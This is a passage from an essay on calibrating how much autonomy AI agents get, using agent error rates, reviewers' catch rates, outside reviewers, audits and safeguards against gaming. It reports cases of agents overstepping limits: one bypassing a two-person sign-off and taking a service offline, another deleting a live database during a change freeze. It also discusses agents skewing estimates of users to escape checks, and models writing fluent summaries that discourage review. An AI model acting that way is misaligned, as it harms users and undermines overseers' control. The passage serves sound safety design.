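Tests find only the mistakes someone thought to test for. Every part can pass while the whole is wrong, for example if the agent left out a bank account. Clearer displays may also help less than designers hope. In an early comparison in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements. But the final display, which built on these results, made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

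An undo button can limit the damage from missed errors, but Wang and colleagues point out that it works only if the action preserves whatever is needed to reverse it. The incidents they describe include a deletion that bypassed the recycle bin, backups that disappeared along with the database, and a person who lost their place in a queue that then moved on. Developers can protect files by giving an agent copies and keeping it away from the backups, but they can't protect against a mistaken payment, email or tax return this way, so those need to be checked beforehand.

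### Use an outside reviewer

When the stakes are high and the user can't judge the work, the agent can ask someone who can, as Utah's pilot does with physicians. For the owner, that person might be a chartered accountant. This adds cost and delay, and the accountant may lack information that the owner has, so the agent should send the owner's answers along with the books.

The reviewer also needs independence and enough time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. Doctronic's own physicians would not meet that standard. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns about organisations that include an expert only to absorb liability, without giving them real control. An accountant with one minute for each tax return would be in that position.

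An agent can also get past a reviewer by accident. Wang and colleagues describe how, in December 2025, Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, which took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A safer system would require two people to approve such a change, regardless of whose access the agent has.

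### A rule that combines the policies

The rule needs four main figures for each kind of job:

- **Stakes**: the value of a right action, V, and the loss from a wrong one, L.
- **Reversibility**: the chance, u, that somebody notices a wrong action in time and can undo it. The remaining loss is (1 − u) × L.
- **Error rate**: the upper limit on the agent's error rate, from tests with known answers.
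- **Catch rate**: the lower bound on the user's catch rate for this kind of mistake, from planted-error tests.

It also needs the cost of a review and the reviewer's wrongful rejection rate. The system then takes these steps:

1. Use the review model to calculate the average value of letting the agent act alone, asking the user, and asking an outside reviewer.
2. Choose the available option with the highest value.
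3. Decline the job if every available option has a value of zero or less.
4. If one mistake could cost more than the people affected can bear, require approval from someone whose lower bound is above a fixed minimum, such as 60%, or decline.

The last step is necessary because an average can hide a small chance of ruin. The reversibility figure depends on people as well as software, because the owner can reverse a wrong ledger entry with one click but must first learn that it is wrong.

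Suppose each batch is worth $100 if it is correct. The agent made no mistakes on 60 test batches, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 5%. Each user was then tested on 60 planted errors. The accountant caught 48, the bookkeeper 30 and the owner six, so the lower bounds on their catch rates are 68%, 37% and 4%. The outside reviewer, who has taken many more tests, has a lower bound of 75%. A review costs $5 of a user's time, or $20 for the outside reviewer. The owner wrongly rejects 10% of correct batches, and the others wrongly reject 5%.

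| Job | Remaining loss | Owner | Bookkeeper | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match bank transactions | $200 | Act | Act | Act |
| Decide whether purchases were private | $1,000 | Ask the user | Ask the owner | Ask the owner |
| Post the month's entries | $1,000 | Ask an outside reviewer; if none, act | Ask an outside reviewer; if none, ask the user | Ask the user |
| File the tax return | $3,000 | Ask an outside reviewer; if none, decline | Ask an outside reviewer; if none, decline | Ask the user |

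Matching errors would cost $400, but half are found in time to undo. For private purchases, the owner caught 54 of 60 planted errors and wrongly rejected 2% of correct entries, so the owner's review is worth about $78 a batch. The owner therefore becomes the outside reviewer when the bookkeeper or accountant is the user.

For the month's entries, review by the accountant is worth $69.25, by the outside reviewer $57.75, by the bookkeeper $53.75 and by the owner $32.50. Letting the agent act alone is worth $45. For the tax return, only review by the accountant ($37.25) or the outside reviewer ($32.75) is worth more than zero.

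The bookkeeper is a borderline case. If her true catch rate is 50%, her own review of the month's entries is worth $60.25, slightly more than the outside reviewer's. But proving this would take nearly 400 planted errors and save her only $2.50 a batch. The firm should stop testing once a more exact figure would barely change the decision.

### Expiry, updates and audits

Permissions should expire after a fixed period, or sooner if the user stops checking that kind of work. An entrustable professional activity likewise expires when a doctor stops practising. Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents in which permission users gave for one purpose gradually extended to others. In one, Microsoft Copilot kept revealing cached material from code repositories after their owners made them private or deleted them.

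A new model can change the agent's error rate and the kinds of mistakes it makes, so the user's old catch rate becomes less reliable. After an update, the agent should need more approval until it passes its tests again. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each higher level of autonomy. Retesting every user might take longer than the gap between updates, so the developer could instead test a sample of owners, bookkeepers and accountants on the new model's mistakes and adjust the estimated catch rates for everyone else.

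Random audits are a further check on the figures. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) also notes that approvals alone don't show whether anybody examined the work. An outside reviewer should audit some batches that users approved and some that the agent handled alone. At $20 per audit, auditing one batch in 20 would add $1 to the average cost of a batch. A firm with 260 batches a year would get only 13 audits, too few to measure its error rate. But 1,000 such firms would together get 13,000, enough to show whether a new model was noticeably worse. As in Utah, auditing a small sample improves the figures but doesn't protect each customer.

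### Who sets the level?

There is some reason to let the agent set its own level of autonomy, since it has access to the task, the user's questions and signs of its own uncertainty. But a low estimate of the user's ability can give the agent more freedom. Suppose the bookkeeper has no outside reviewer for the month's entries. Having her review them is better than letting the agent act alone as long as her catch rate is above about 20%. The lower bound on her catch rate from testing is 37%, so the agent should ask her to review the entries. If it could use its own estimate of 15% instead, it would act alone.

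A high estimate can also let the agent do more. Without an outside reviewer, the agent must decline the bookkeeper's tax return unless her lower bound is above about 43%. If it could rate her at 60%, it could file the return with her approval.

Neither error requires a hostile agent. Training that rewards finished tasks could favour whichever estimate allows the task to continue.

The safeguard should therefore restrict the agent's decisions rather than its opinion of the user. Someone else sets the maximum autonomy for each job, and the agent may only lower it. The agent may ask instead of acting, go to an outside reviewer instead of the user, or decline. It may never remove a check because it considers the user incompetent. The user can always stop the agent, whatever their catch rate.

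The limit also has to be in software that the agent can't change. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent treats a ban in a prompt as just one request to weigh against others.

Under this arrangement, the average value of a batch falls by $12.50 when the agent asks the owner to approve the month's entries instead of acting alone. An agent that asked too often could also wear the user down until they raised the limit. The agent should therefore prefer an outside reviewer when it doubts the user, and the developer should monitor how often it asks. Still, too many requests are easy to notice, whereas an agent that wrongly removes a check also removes a chance to discover its mistakes.

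In a company, the employer can set the limit. *Separating Capability from Permission* ties the permitted autonomy level to how much accountability an organisation will accept for the agent. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a software team that keeps a written record of the level allowed for each kind of work. Routine updates to outside code run unattended, ordinary features get a review at the end, and changes to the login system need an approved plan and step-by-step review. A written record shows when somebody has loosened a control.

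The firm's owner has no such team and may be overconfident, and a regulator knows little about the firm. They could divide the work with independent testers, who would measure the agent's error rate and how often typical users catch its errors. The regulator would set minimum checks for dangerous actions, like the "safety floors" that *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes for financial transactions and health data. The owner could choose any level of autonomy within those limits, and the agent could act more cautiously than the owner requires.

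### Commercial pressure and gaming

Developers shouldn't be the only ones to measure these figures, because they have an interest in granting more autonomy. An agent that keeps stopping may lose customers to one that doesn't. A developer that wrote its own planted errors could make them easy to find so that more users qualify.

The same pressure can affect training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tired users may approve any explanation that sounds fluent. A model trained on those approvals may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that discourage careful review. An independent body could reduce both risks by choosing the planted errors and running the random audits.

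Users can cheat too. Someone who rejects everything is easy to detect because their wrongful rejection rate will be high. Someone who gets an accountant to take the test is harder to catch, but unannounced planted errors in later work should expose them. A user or an agent could also split a $3,000 payment into 15 payments of $200, each small enough for the agent to make alone, so the rule should apply to the total, as the earlier payment limit did.

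### Paternalism and unequal access

Adults are usually free to take risks with their own money, and the owner could reasonably resent software that won't file a tax return because of a failed test. This objection is good when only the owner would bear the loss, but weaker when others would, as with the photographs that belonged to Davidov's wife.

The system could explain the consequences plainly and then let users accept more risk, if the loss would be theirs and they could bear it. The overrides by British traders show that a click is poor evidence of an informed choice. The FCA describes a similar conflict in a discussion paper on investments, where it aims to support innovation while making it harder for ordinary consumers to buy inappropriate investments, partly by testing consumers and slowing their decisions.

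The rule also benefits users more when they need less help. For the tax return, the agent is worth $37.25 to the accountant, $32.75 to an owner with an outside reviewer and nothing to an owner without one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that safety could become a "luxury good", with poorer users relying on agents whose work nobody has verified. It calls for a minimum level of reliability for everyone. A developer could include some outside reviews in the subscription, or several small firms could share an accountant.

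An agent that declines to file the return could still prepare a draft and list the uncertain points. An accountant might then charge less to finish the return than to prepare it from the receipts.

### Users who stop practising

People who qualify as reviewers may later lose their ability to review. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires, because people get less practice at examining evidence and doing the work.

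Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied what happens just after people lose access to AI. In one experiment, 585 people practised fraction problems with or without a GPT-5 assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. Its former users solved 71% of the last three problems, while the others solved 77%. An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but the way it excluded participants may have left more weak ones in the AI group.

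In the later experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. They chose how to use the assistant, so motivation may explain some of that difference. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the results probably reflect missed practice or less willingness to try, not the loss of an established skill.

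Evidence from experienced professionals is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After their clinics introduced AI that helps find growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods without randomising, so differences between the patients in each period may have contributed to the drop.

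Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after they used AI, and found no significant loss or gain of skill. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the result doesn't rule out a loss like the one in Poland.

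Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish between losing a skill, never developing it, and learning the AI's mistakes. An accountant who is out of practice may only need to do some work unaided, whereas a bookkeeper who has always used an agent may need training. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss planted errors could be given a break, a different task or retraining, and that reviewers should regularly work without AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly suggests giving people some tasks that an agent could have done. None of these measures guarantees that reviewers will keep catching errors at the same rate, so the firm would still need to retest them.

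### Too few reviewers, or none

If many firms send work to outside accountants, they may become scarce and expensive. At $20 a review, if an error would cost more than about $660, outside review is better than letting the agent act alone. At $40, that threshold rises to about $1,190. The tax return would still be worth reviewing, but the month's entries would not, so reviewers would move to the riskiest jobs. If no reviewer is free for the tax return, the agent should wait or decline rather than file it alone.

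A second AI model could check some of the work. But *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that relying on a few models can cause failures to happen together, and a reviewing model may miss the same mistakes as the agent. It also warns that agents may take over the simple tasks through which junior staff become experts. Firms that give agents all their routine bookkeeping now could have fewer accountants able to review it in ten years.

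Some agents may do work that no available person can check. Everyone's catch rate is then close to zero, so the agent can only act alone or decline. Nobody can measure its error rate by reviewing its work either. Sometimes people can judge the work by its results, as when they see whether a forecast came true without following the reasoning behind it. A proof checker can also confirm a proof that is too long for anyone to read, although a person still has to check that it proves the right statement.

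If no such test exists, the people affected can limit what the agent can reach, for example by letting it work only on copies or with a small budget. When the job is too dangerous even for that, the agent should decline. This could mean losing good work from an agent that was right, but nobody could yet tell that agent from one that was confidently wrong.
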